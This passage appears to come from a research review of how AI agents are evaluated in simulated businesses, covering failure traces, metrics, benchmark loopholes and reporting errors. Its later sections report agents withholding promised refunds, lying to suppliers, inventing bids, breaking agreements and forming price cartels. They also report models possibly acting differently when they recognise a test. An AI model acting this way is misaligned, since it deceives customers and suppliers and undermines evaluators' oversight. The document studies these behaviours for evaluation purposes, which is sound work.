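The evaluator also has to find the right month to test. One way is to hand the firm over to a competent rule-based policy at each point in the run. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of survival if the firm takes action *a* in state *s* and the rule makes every later decision. The loss from the agent's actual action in month *t* is

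Lₜ = maxₐ Q(sₜ, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

The first serious error is in the first month when this loss exceeds a preset threshold, such as five percentage points. As before, the rule should use only what the agent could have known, and each continuation should draw new random events, so that bad luck isn't counted as the agent's error. With 1,000 continuations per action, each survival estimate will be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true value two-thirds of the time.

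Some failures can't be traced to a single month. In the earlier rescue example, a firm with six months of cash had a 73% chance of saving itself by requesting funds every month. Skipping one month cuts that chance to 60%, skipping two cuts it to 45%, and skipping three cuts it to 30%. Skipping all six reduces it to zero, but no single month accounts for much more than a fifth of the loss. It's more accurate to report such a failure as six months of inaction than to pick one month.

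### Reading the lender's traces

Han and colleagues describe two failed runs month by month. The first is the GPT-5.4 run described earlier, in which the agent followed a default forecast instead of its own warning about cash and then kept passing.

A handover test would probably put the first costly error after month 24, when the balance began to fall, rather than at the forecast. Passing in month 0 did no immediate harm, because cash rose for two years. By month 27 the firm had lost $6 million in three months, and the agent passed without making any tool calls. Cash sank to $1.9 million in month 34 and then recovered to $15 million by month 52, which matched the starting balance and gave the agent a second chance to raise more. It made no tool calls in the last 11 months and went bankrupt in month 59.

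The log also shows how far the agent's beliefs drifted from the truth. In month 27 it reported $37.4 million in cash when it had $34.4 million, an overstatement of 9%. In month 57 it reported $10.66 million when it had $6.3 million, 69% too high, and a month later its figure was more than 11 times the real balance. Relying on old figures became more dangerous as the balance fell. A script could extract the stated balance from every month of every run and plot the error, which would be much quicker than reading the transcripts.

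Qwen3.5-397B's run looks like the opposite. From month 0 to month 33, it made 100 tool calls: 46 to check the market, 45 to run forecasts and 9 to check its cash. It never opened the financial documents, and it didn't close the books in any of its five runs.

Han and colleagues attribute the failure to relying too heavily on forecasts. The trace suggests, more specifically, that the agent mistook an input to the forecast for something it could control. For months, it compared loan growth of 0.89%, 2% and 3%, and in month 18 it "chose" 3%, but none of its three actions sets loan growth. The loan book kept shrinking, from $29.3 million to $27.5 million between months 19 and 21, while the agent reaffirmed its 3% strategy. In month 31 it ran four more forecasts and changed its growth rate to zero, which again had no effect on the firm.

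The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B also rated the risk as low at first, but it closed the books immediately and requested funds by month 3. Its stated reason was to grow the portfolio "aggressively", which was doubtful because the agent doesn't control lending, but the early request was still useful. By month 27, Qwen had made four funding requests and closed the books five times. GPT-5.4 reasoned better in its first month but did worse, so an evaluator who graded only the written reasoning could easily have preferred the wrong agent.

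A trace is also an incomplete record of why a model acted. The model's stated reason may have had little influence on the choice, so the tests in the table change something and observe the result.

### Three agents on one seed

*Procedural Graphs* gives a closer comparison because three versions of an agent built on Grok 4.1 Fast approached the lender's first crisis on the same seed. The paper's version of the simulator rejects a funding request while another is pending.

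In month 31, the unaided agent saw that cash had fallen by about $7.4 million to $14.2 million. At that rate, the money would last about two months. The agent misunderstood the figures, wrote that its runway was more than 12 months, and closed the books.

A month later, with $6.2 million left, it requested $20 million in equity. The request was late and too small. Such a request raises $17 million on average under the original rules, which would have covered little more than two months at the rate the firm was losing cash. By month 33 it had $683,000 and asked for debt, which the simulator rejected because the equity request was still pending.

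The second agent kept a summary of past events. In month 29, it recognised that it had only four months of cash left and wrote that it would raise $18 million, but it entered the amount as 18. It repeated this error in later months, so even a successful request would have raised less than $20.

The third agent followed the guidance described later in this section. It asked for equity in month 27, received $28.8 million in month 30 and immediately requested another $50 million. It waited for the money and survived all 132 months. One seed isn't enough to tell how common each mistake is. But a single label such as "poor planning" is not very useful, because a check that rejects implausibly small amounts might have rescued the second agent but would not have helped the first.

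### Earlier breakdowns

The best-known failure traces come from the first Vending-Bench paper, published in 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs. It describes runs in which models forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or fell into long loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. When the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a crime to the FBI.

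The model's first damaging error was not checking whether the goods had arrived, though its later email to the FBI gets the attention. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when runs broke down and when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory does not adequately explain the failures.

Andon Labs reports different problems in newer models. In February 2026, after testing Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that the best models no longer struggled to stay coherent, and that Opus 4.6 stood out for its negotiation, pricing and choice of suppliers. But the model also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Unlike a breakdown, which usually lowers the final balance, a withheld refund raises it, so an evaluator who reads only the logs of failed runs will miss this kind of fault.

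### Measures computed from logs

Reading traces is slow, and a reader can pick a striking trace over a typical one. Measures computed the same way for every run avoid both problems, but some show more about the causes of failure than others.

In CEO-Bench, besides measuring the share of advertising money spent on the best channel, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' four-week cash forecasts from the first four weeks with what happened. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. The stronger agents also used the word "if" more often in their notes, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of planning for different outcomes.

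Another measure was the share of development money aimed at particular customer groups. It was 88% for Fable 5, 51% for Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max, 19% for GLM 5.1 and 11% for Grok 4.20.

All of these are correlations, and there are specific reasons for caution:

- The advertising, forecasting and "if" comparisons set two of the best models against three of the worst. Strong models do most things better, so almost any sensible measure would separate these groups.
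- Survival may improve the advertising measure, instead of the other way round. Grok 4.20 lasted 36 days on average, which gave it little time to learn which channels worked.
- A percentage error grows as the balance shrinks. Missing by $100,000 is an error of 11% with $900,000 in the bank and 200% with $50,000, so agents that are already failing will look like worse forecasters.

An evaluator could test the advertising explanation by giving an agent the true table of channels and changing nothing else. If its final cash barely changed, not knowing the best channel wasn't what held it back.

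After each day's business in OutfitterBench, Huang and colleagues checked whether the rental shop was on course to have the equipment for each booking it had accepted. On an average day, GPT 6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6 Luna were on course to be short of equipment for 6% to 9% of bookings, and the other four models for 21% to 34%.

Models with fewer shortages tended to make more profit, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across the seven models. But Opus had far fewer shortages than MiMo V2.6 Flash and still created slightly less value, so avoiding shortages wasn't enough to guarantee a better result.

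They also calculated the return on capital, meaning what the shop earned from its equipment per 100 yuan tied up for a day, after servicing and wear. Sol earned 1.38 yuan, and Opus and Luna each earned a little under 1. This measure can't explain much by itself because all the shops tied up similar amounts of capital, so it closely tracks operating profit, which is already part of the score.

Examining individual actions comes closer to showing cause. Huang and colleagues checked projected supply just before and just after an agent confirmed a booking. About 2% to 5% of confirmations by Sol, Opus and Luna left an earlier booking short of equipment, compared with 14% to 20% for the other models. Nothing else changed between the two checks, so the confirmation caused the projected shortage. The shortage may not have cost money, because a later delivery or cancellation could have resolved it.

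This method can trace a cost to a mistake made well before it. On day 82, Sol accepted a booking that needed the shop's only long-lasting lantern, although it had just looked up an earlier booking for overlapping dates. Replaying the decision showed that declining would have kept the lantern free for the earlier customer. Sol noticed the conflict on day 88, but a log of costs alone would show the loss only on day 90, when Sol cancelled the earlier booking and paid 40.50 yuan in compensation.

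### The same customer at two prices

Huang and colleagues also found 77 bookings that both Opus and Sol had completed for the same customer, with the same equipment, dates and service. Opus charged less in 75 of them. Its average rent was 16.93 yuan and Sol's was 25.28.

This is strong evidence that Opus undercharged these customers, because each of them accepted the higher price from Sol. But the comparison leaves out customers who turned Sol down, and a lower price may have made sense for them, so it doesn't show that Opus should have raised every price.

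The price differences on matched bookings also directly account for only about a sixth of Sol's lead over Opus. They add up to 643 yuan over two seasons, or 321 per season, while Sol's average lead was 1,921 yuan. Low prices may have cost Opus more money indirectly. Opus rented out a table, chairs and cookware for four days for 33 yuan, where Sol got 60, and later set aside other offers because the cookware was taken.

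### Replaying a day with one limit relaxed

Huang and colleagues used the counterfactual replays described earlier to test whether a shop was holding back equipment it could have rented out. On 40 dates in each run, they raised one product's walk-in limit by one unit. They counted a gain only if the equipment would be back at least three days before it was needed for a booking.

Relaxing a limit would have helped Luna on 31.25% of the dates and Sol on 12.5%. In one case, Luna had stopped walk-in customers from renting a sleeping pad 12 days before another customer was due to collect it. With the limit relaxed, the shop could have rented it out and had it back a week before the pickup, for a gain of 9.76 yuan.

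These replays show how the limit affected that day's business. They can't show what it cost over the season, because the agent can't respond to the change and the same pad might account for gains on several dates. A low score isn't always good. MiMo had no gains on one seed, but it also left many bookings short of equipment, so it had little spare capacity to rent out safely.

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
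|---|---|---|
| Advertising on the best channel; forecast error | Stronger agents did better on both | Whether either one made them stronger |
| Bookings short of equipment; return on capital | Profitable shops generally did better on both | How much each contributed to profit |
| Supply before and after a confirmation | The confirmation created a projected shortage | Whether the shortage cost money |
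| Matched bookings | Opus charged less than these customers would pay | The best price for other customers |
| Relaxed limit | The limit reduced one day's estimated income | The effect on the season |

### Giving the agent a routine

If agents fail because they don't know what to do each month, telling them should help. *Procedural Graphs* (September 2026) tests this with a diagram of steps. Each point in the diagram is a tool call, a reasoning step or a status, and each arrow carries a condition, advice and a warning. For example, an arrow from the cash forecast to a funding request might apply when cash falls below a safety margin, with advice to ask early because the money takes months to arrive and a warning against making a second request while one is pending.

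Before each decision, the software finds the agent's last step in the diagram and selects the part up to two steps ahead. A separate call to the same language model turns that part and the agent's three latest steps into advice for the current situation. The agent reads the advice but doesn't have to follow it. The lender's diagram has only 11 points and 13 arrows.

The researchers ran four models 50 times each on the lender, with and without this guidance:

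| Model | Survival, unguided and guided | Average months survived | Tool calls a month | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% → 58% | 90 → 99 | 0.13 → 0.36 | $152M → $130M |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% → 34% | 50 → 79 | 0.89 → 3.18 | $22M → $38M |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26% → 40% | 64 → 75 | 0.47 → 0.40 | $27M → $30M |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% → 0% | 34 → 41 | 18.9 → 12.5 | $0 → $9M |

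Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001, Fisher's test). For Sonnet and Grok, the p-values are about 0.2, so their gains are less certain than they appear from the percentages.

The number of tool calls doesn't explain survival. With guidance, Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro made more calls and Grok made fewer, yet all three survived more often. Without guidance, Gemini 3.5 Flash made almost 19 calls a month, many of them repeated checks of the same figures, and never survived.

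The researchers argue that early fundraising tracks survival, which makes sense because money arrives after a delay. Their evidence for this is thinner than their survival figures. They report how much each agent raised but not how early it first asked, and guided Sonnet survived more often while raising less. Total money raised also depends partly on survival, because a firm that lasts longer has more time to raise it. A direct test would force one large funding request in month 3 of an otherwise unguided run. If survival rose as much as it does with the full guidance, the early request would be the part of the guidance that matters.

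The guided agents also had the advantage that their guidance could draw on 50 practice runs, while the unguided agents started with nothing. *Procedural Graphs* partly controls for this by testing other ways of reusing the same practice. With Sonnet, plain summaries of past runs raised survival to 56%, almost as high as the diagram's 58%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, survival with summaries was only 22%, and with Grok, summaries lowered it to 16%. So for Sonnet, having some record of past runs may matter more than the form it takes.

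### Ten rounds of refinement

In a second experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash started with an empty diagram and revised it over ten rounds. In each round, the model played practice runs, compared the better ones with the worse ones, and proposed changes to the diagram. The researchers kept a change only if survival didn't fall on 20 separate validation runs.

The first round produced a monthly routine of checking the cash, forecasting it, saving a note, checking the market, and then deciding whether to raise money. Survival on the validation runs rose from zero to 45%. The second round added a step for rereading old notes, which raised survival to 80% and cut tool calls to about three a month.

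The researchers kept nothing from the next four rounds. One proposal lowered the cash level at which the agent should ask for money, and survival dropped by 15 points. Round 7 removed passing from the diagram, so each month's routine ended with the agent either requesting funding or closing the books. Validation survival reached 90% in round 8 and stayed there in round 9. The researchers rejected the changes from round 10.

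The final version survived 17 of 20 test runs (85%) that had not been used to choose the diagram, compared with none without the diagram, a difference far too large to be luck. An intermediate version had scored 95% on the test runs, but the researchers reported the 85% because picking the best test result would have inflated the figure. The next section discusses whether the routine would work in a different economy.

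The content of the routine made the difference, because the same model had survived none of its 50 guided runs in the main comparison. It raised $9 million on average in those runs and $82 million with the refined diagram.

### The same decision in different wording

A model may also have learned the right policy but fail to use it in a particular setting. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests for this by giving a model the same decision in four forms.

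The agent faces 60 tasks in a row, drawn from eight hidden types. It can build at most three tools, and each tool handles every later task of its type. Three types are common, at about 28% of tasks each, and five are rare, at 3% each, but the agent doesn't know which types are common. If it builds a tool the first time a type appears, it risks wasting the tool on a rare type. Waiting for a second appearance loses only one point. Waiting earns 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 for building at the first appearance.

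In the most abstract form, the tasks are coloured balls and the agent chooses to keep or pass. The next form replaces the balls with mathematics problems. The third requires the agent to write code whenever it claims a type, although the code doesn't affect the score. In the last form, the agent writes scripts that have to work. The table shows the share of each model's commitments that it made at first sight.

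| Model | Coloured balls | Mathematics problems | Code required | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models mostly waited when the tasks were balls, but almost never waited when they had to build working scripts. With balls, Opus wrote that it was too early to commit, but with scripts it started on the first problem it saw. Wang and Xu call the ability to wait suppressed rather than absent, and suspect that coding practice during training teaches models to solve the problem in front of them.

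The comparison within each model is convincing because the hidden sequences are identical. However, Wang and Xu ran the GPT models with reasoning mode off, because OpenAI's interface rejected the tools otherwise. They think reasoning is unlikely to close the gap, but extra deliberation might help a model weigh a current task against future ones.

Building at first sight is also almost as good as waiting if an agent assumes that any mix of common and rare types is equally likely. Under that assumption, waiting earns 37.0 points on average and building immediately earns 36.7. Waiting has a large advantage in the test because Wang and Xu designed every sequence to include a rare type among the first three tasks. The sudden change in behaviour is therefore better evidence than the high rates.

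The same method would work for the lender. An evaluator could first describe a water tank that holds 14 litres and loses 7 a month, with deliveries that take one to six months and often fail, and ask the agent when to order more. The next version would use the same numbers to describe a company's cash. The agent would then face the decision in a saved month of the simulation, with its tools and notes, and finally in a full run. An agent that orders water at once but takes no action as finance chief understands the delay. It more likely failed to notice the danger in time or to connect it to the available action.

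### A missing routine or a missing ability

The gains from refinement show that Gemini 3.5 Flash could carry out a sound monthly routine once it had one. The same model proposed the changes to the diagram, which suggests that it could also write such a routine. But it didn't work one out during its first attempt, before it had seen any firm go bankrupt.

The model did have help from the researchers, who ran the practice, scored it and threw out changes that made things worse. Their instructions for editing diagrams also mention two example steps, "Month_Start" and "Decide_Capital", and both appear in the routine from the first round. Those names may have hinted that the agent should decide on funding every month.

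An agent that can follow a routine also can't necessarily judge whether the routine is good. On a dialogue test in *Procedural Graphs*, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 87.5% of the time without guidance and 58.9% with a diagram that a human expert had written. Refining that diagram over several rounds raised success to 92.9%. The agent seems to have followed the original diagram's bad advice, even though it did better without guidance.

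Wang and Xu found that training had a similar limit. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to wait in the ball game, and it went from committing at first sight 74% of the time to 6%. It also waited when coins or arrows replaced the balls, but the training did not make it wait more on mathematics problems.

For the lender, an evaluator could separate the two explanations by changing a rule after the agent has learned its routine. Suppose funding now takes 7 to 12 months to arrive, and the prompt says so. An agent that understands why the routine works will request funding about six months sooner, while one that only follows the steps will keep requesting it at the old cash level and run out of money.

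## When a score misleads

An agent can do well in one economy but fail in another, which the test with slower funding is meant to detect. The agent may remember the history that the simulator replays, or its guidance may suit only one timetable of crises. Loose rules, reporting errors and dishonest profits can also inflate a score.

### Remembering the economy

In EnterpriseArena, Han and colleagues replaced dates with labels such as "Jan 2xx0" so agents couldn't prepare for the pandemic from memory. But the market tool still returns real values. In its first month, GPT-5.4 looked up a two-year Treasury yield of 0.55%. US unemployment was 5.7% at the time, and together the figures point to the winter of 2014–15. A model that worked this out could expect unemployment to jump from 4.4% to 14.8% in month 63, which is April 2020.

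Research on economic forecasting suggests that removing dates isn't enough to stop a model from relying on memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) argues that masking removes some cues but leaves subtler ones that can still prompt recall. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found in 2025 that models could reconstruct masked names and dates from small clues.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is unreliable too. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) give models economic figures for a past date, forbid them to use later knowledge, and ask for a forecast. In one example, the figures are for May 2005 and the model has to predict the US interest rate a year later. Kimi-K2 answered 5.0%, which matched the actual rate.

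That could be good reasoning, since the model's explanation cites earlier periods when rates rose by about two percentage points in a year. To find out, Eliseev and Seleznev keep the figures the same but move the stated date to well after the model's release. A model that ignores later knowledge should give the same spread of forecasts for both dates, but none of the models they tested did. Failing this test makes a model's good record on past data hard to trust, though it doesn't prove that the model recalled the answer, because an odd future date might change a forecast for other reasons.

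For the lender, the simplest test is to ask the model to name the year. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) has a useful prompt to adapt, which asks whether the model truly remembers an event and requires details that it could know only from memory. An evaluator could show a model unlabelled 24-month series of market data and ask for the year and the next month's unemployment rate for each. Half of the series should come from a generated economy, to catch models that claim to recognise everything. A model that names the right year for 18 of 20 real series, and claims to recognise only 2 of 20 generated ones, clearly remembers the period.

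An agent that remembers the market from the period being simulated might not use that memory when it runs the firm. To check, the evaluator could alter every market figure enough to disguise the period while keeping conditions about as favourable. If agents then raise much less money in the two years before the pandemic, memory was probably helping them.

The published results show little sign of this. Most firms failed between months 40 and 60 (May 2018 to January 2020), too early to benefit from knowing about the pandemic. Memory is therefore a poor explanation for the low scores, but it could inflate a future agent's high score. It may also have helped the two finance professionals, who lived through those years.

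In the version of the simulator used in *Procedural Graphs*, remembering real market history could harm an agent. The market data appear to follow that history, since an agent saw a VIX of 10.51 in month 30 and the real index was near record lows in mid-2017. But the simulated crises begin in months 32, 59 and 112, which would be September 2017, December 2019 and May 2024, and no US recession began in any of those months. An agent that recognised 2017 would therefore have good reason to expect calm.

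Forecasting researchers can avoid the problem by asking for predictions before the figures come out, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does. A live version of the lender's 132 months would take 11 years, so generated or reshuffled economies are the practical alternative.

### Learning when the crises come

The refined diagram in *Procedural Graphs* raised survival from zero to 85% on held-out test runs. Those runs had new random seeds but the same three crises in the same months as the practice runs. Testing on new seeds helps detect overfitting to one firm's random events, but not to the crisis schedule.

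The agent isn't told when the crises will come, but the model that edits the diagram reads logs of practice runs, which show when firms get into trouble. Its instructions warn against overfitting to "specific details of a single trajectory", but it could still learn the timetable of crises, which is the same in every trajectory.

In one trace, the guided Grok agent wrote in month 30, two months before the first crisis, that it was raising equity "ahead of the projected contraction". This raises the suspicion that the projection came from the guidance, but it may have come from the agent's own forecast. The published excerpt doesn't show which.

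The monthly routine of checking cash, forecasting and deciding whether to raise money would be sensible in almost any economy. The numbers in the advice, such as the cash level at which the agent should ask for more, are the parts most likely to suit only one timetable.

The researchers also report what they call cross-dataset validation on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. They used separate diagrams for each, so the results are evidence that the method of refining diagrams works on other tasks, but not that the lender's diagram would work with different crises.

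A direct test would freeze the diagram and move the crises. The new timetable might simply be harder, so the evaluator also needs a fixed rule that nobody tuned on the original one. With invented survival rates, the comparison might look like this:

| | Original crises | Moved crises |
|---|---|---|
| Refined diagram | 85% | 50% |
| Untuned rule | 70% | 40% |

The diagram loses 35 points and the rule loses 30, so most of the diagram's drop comes from the harder economy. If the rule had stayed at 70%, the diagram's drop would probably have meant that it depended on the old timetable. The test needs more than 20 runs per setting, because with 20, even a fall from 17 survivors to 10 gives a p-value of about 0.04.

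A benchmark builder can also check how much of a score timing alone can earn by writing a blind schedule, a policy that requests fixed amounts in fixed months and never looks at the firm or the market. The builder finds the best such schedule for the original crises, then tests it with the crises moved to different dates. If the schedule does as well on the original path as a policy that watches the firm's cash, an agent can pass the benchmark without observing the firm or the market.

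The lasting fix is to draw the start, depth and length of each crisis separately for every world seed. Some runs should have no crisis for the first eight years. But these calm runs will penalise needless caution only if raising money has a cost, and it has almost none under EnterpriseArena's original score. The builder would first have to subtract debts and new investors' shares from the score.

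Han and colleagues chose a long horizon so that agents would meet several phases of the economic cycle. This helps expose a policy that works only in good times, but agents still face only one sequence of good and bad times. The paper also lists overfitting to the simulator as a risk of its benchmark.

### Finding loopholes before agents do

The first EnterpriseArena paper mentions no limit on the size of a funding request. *Procedural Graphs* describes a cap that varies with the economy and the firm's health, and that limited one equity request to $28.8 million. It's unclear whether the first version had this cap. The two finance professionals raised about $69 million per successful request, so any cap in that version must have been much higher at times.

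If there is no cap and the first equity request has a 60% chance of success, an agent that asks for $1 billion in month 0 and then passes for the rest of the run can expect $510 million. That is more than three times the professionals' average score.

Under the original rules, the collection rate also can't fall below 85%, while repayment rates in *Procedural Graphs* fall as low as 40%. These may be different quantities, but the firm in the later paper seems to face a much harsher economy. Scores from the two papers shouldn't go into one ranking, and any score should come with the simulator's version number.

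Trying a few extreme actions by hand catches only the loopholes that the builder has thought of. A more thorough search before release could go as follows:

1. Search simple policies automatically. Ten starting months, ten request sizes and five limits on the number of requests make 500 policies. With 20 seeds each, that is 10,000 runs, which are cheap without a language model.
2. Look at where the best policies lie. If the best request size is always the largest one allowed, the rules probably lack a cost or a limit.
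3. Send malformed inputs, such as negative amounts or two requests at once. In careless code, a request for −$10 million of debt might cancel debt the firm really owes.
4. Give a strong coding agent the simulator's source code and ask for the highest score by any means, then have people read what it did.

After release, the builder should check where the money came from in the highest-scoring runs. The professionals started with $15 million in cash and raised $207.1 million, but finished with $136.7 million, $85.4 million less than the two combined. For Qwen3.5-9B, the best model, the shortfall was $42.1 million. Some of this cash went into loans that still had value, and some may have repaid debt, so not all of it was lost. But a reader who saw only the scores could easily mistake these firms for very profitable ones.

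To tell a surprising but legitimate strategy from a loophole, evaluators can reasonably ask whether it could work in a real firm and whether the owner would want it. Raising money years before a downturn passes that test, while a $1 billion investment in a lender with 5,000 customers doesn't.

### Numbers that don't add up

A reporting mistake can make the score from a sound run misleading. The abstract of the first EnterpriseArena paper gives a survival rate of 16% across 11 models. The "average" row in its results table gives 26%, and neither is the average of the 11 rates listed.

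| What the average includes | Survival | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models, without Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | $16.0 million |
| All 11 models | 19% | $16.9 million |
| All 11 models and the human players | 26% | $28.2 million |

The table's "average" row therefore appears to include the human players, which makes the average model score look two thirds higher than it was. The 16% figure fits only if Gemini is excluded.

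Gemini also has the survival rate of 50%, which is impossible with five runs because they can only produce multiples of 20%. Psychologists use GRIM, a check that Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced, to find averages that a sample of the stated size couldn't produce. Gemini's average lifetime of 96 months, with a standard deviation of 49, fits two runs that lasted about 61 and 131 months, which matches the earlier evidence from its scores. If Han and colleagues added two Gemini runs late, this could explain both the 50% and the unchanged 16%.

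The third fault is the conflict, described earlier, over whether the agent can see a loan's interest rate when it requests one. Borrowing is riskier if the agent can't see the rate and lock it in. Between December 2021 and June 2022 (months 83 and 89 of the simulation), the two-year Treasury yield rose from about 0.7% to about 3%, which adds about $460,000 a year in interest on a $20 million loan. Anyone with the code can settle the question by requesting debt in month 83 and comparing the rate shown with the interest the firm later pays.

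The revised abstract by Han and colleagues replaces the 16% with 15.4%, based on 23 models and four agent frameworks. It doesn't mention the loan rate or how the average treats models with different numbers of runs. None of these faults undermines the main finding, because about four fifths of firms failed however one averages the models. They matter more for claims about individual models, especially Gemini. Publishing a file with one row per run and generating every table from it would prevent most such errors.

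### Profit from misconduct

Claude Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs' list of what Opus did along the way, quoted in Inc., includes "lying to suppliers about exclusivity" and colluding on prices. Opus also promised a $3.50 refund and then withheld it.

According to Claude World, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes at the end of the year and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars. It also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut. In fact, it was also buying from the supplier's competitors. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines, it organised a cartel with all three rivals.

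Later models don't show a steady trend:

| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Unpaid refunds, lies to suppliers, a price cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Lower than its predecessors' | Price-fixing only, and less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | About $5,700 | A false rival quote, and price collusion that it started |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, broken agreements, ignored complaints |

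Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was more honest or because it forgot more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* summarizes the result in its title as better alignment and worse performance, but it also offers the second explanation. At maximum effort, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so the harness had to compress its history more than twice as often. Fable 5 misbehaved without earning much. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

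Press reports on Opus 5 merged two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* both present its record $11,182 as the result of a competition. TechFeed explains that this was the average of five runs in which the model played alone. In the competition on July 24, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in that competition. Deals with rivals can't have contributed to its record, because it had no rivals in those runs, but its lies to suppliers might have.

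TechFeed adds that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model may behave well in most settings and badly when its instructions reward only profit. An evaluator could test this by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "keep your promises and obey competition law", and comparing the model's conduct with and without it on the same seeds.

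Andon Labs already reports agents' conduct separately from their financial results, mainly through examples. Examples show what a model can do but not how often it does it, so a benchmark also needs rates with a clear denominator. Suppose 25 customers are entitled to refunds, and the agent promises refunds to 20 of them but pays only 12 of those. It broke 40% of its promises and left 52% of the refunds it owed unpaid. An evaluator should report both rates, because an agent that promised and paid nothing would break no promises but leave every refund unpaid.

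If an agent agrees to fix prices and then undercuts its partners, customers gain from the broken agreement. Counting all 11 of Opus 5's broken agreements as one kind of offence would hide this. It's better to count the attempt to fix prices as collusion and any false promise to a rival as deception. Software can check clear-cut events, such as whether a refund was paid or whether a quoted rival price existed. For vaguer cases, such as threats in emails, a language model can flag possible cases and people can review a sample.

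The evaluator can also estimate how much of the balance came from misconduct. Suppose an agent finishes with $8,000 after withholding $300 in refunds and saving $800 by lying to a supplier. Its adjusted balance is $6,900. The real gain from misconduct may be larger, because money saved early in the year can buy more stock.

A single score that fines the agent for each lie can mislead, because a lie that earns $800 is still profitable after a $100 fine. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting earnings and violations separately and setting a limit on serious violations before the test. An agent that exceeds the limit fails, however much it earned, just as an insolvent firm does.

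### Recognising the simulation

*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the Opus 5 competition knew they were in a simulation, which makes their conduct harder to interpret. If a model believes nobody can be hurt, it may lie freely because it treats lying as part of a game, and the test then exaggerates the danger. It may also behave better than it would in a real shop if it suspects someone is checking its honesty.

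The lender's agents also had strong hints. In one of its last months, GPT-5.4 reasoned about what "score rewards", which is not how a real finance chief would describe the job.

Searching transcripts for words such as "simulation" or "test" gives a first estimate of how often models detect that they are in a simulation, but it will miss cases where the model doesn't mention it. Comparing conduct in runs with and without such mentions also gives only weak evidence, because a model may be more likely to mention the simulation when it is generating an excuse for its conduct.

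A better approach is to vary the cues at random. In one group of runs, the evaluator would tell the agent plainly that the business is simulated. In another, the evaluator would leave this out, avoid mentioning a score, and use realistic emails and irregular prices. If the rate of unpaid refunds is similar in both groups, recognising the simulation probably doesn't affect that behaviour much. If the rates differ, the evaluator should report both and be cautious about applying either to a real business.

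### From simulated shops to real ones

Agents have run real shops, so some comparison is possible. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. In December 2025, Anthropic reported much better results with newer models, but it had also given them better tools, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

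Another agent started with $1,000 and a real vending machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Journalists talked it into giving goods away. According to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*, it also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A simulation in which customers only respond to prices would never reveal that customers can talk the agent into giving goods away.

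Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. Distill Intelligence mentions two of these agents, Luna and Mona, and reports that Mona brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. That figure leaves out rent, wages and stock, so it doesn't show whether the business made a profit and can't be compared with a final balance on Vending-Bench 2.

Epoch AI notes that Vending-Bench 2 builds on experience from real shop deployments. This makes the simulated problems more realistic, but it doesn't show that a model with a higher simulated balance would run a better shop. None of these accounts compares several models' simulated scores with their profits in real shops.

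Results in a simulator will probably differ somewhat from results in real use. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated company's data, notes that a simulator encodes its designers' assumptions, and that matching overall totals doesn't guarantee realistic extremes. A simulated lender could have the right average default rate and still almost never face a year bad enough to ruin a real one. *Argo-Bench* therefore compares agents with each other and does not estimate how they would perform at a real company. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out funding droughts lasting several years, and they warn against treating a high score as a sign that an agent is ready for real use.

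A direct study would give several models similar shops and compare their real profits with their simulated ones. It would be expensive. With six models, the rank correlation between real and simulated profits would have to be at least 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Differences in location and customers would make a correlation that high unlikely even if the simulation were quite good.

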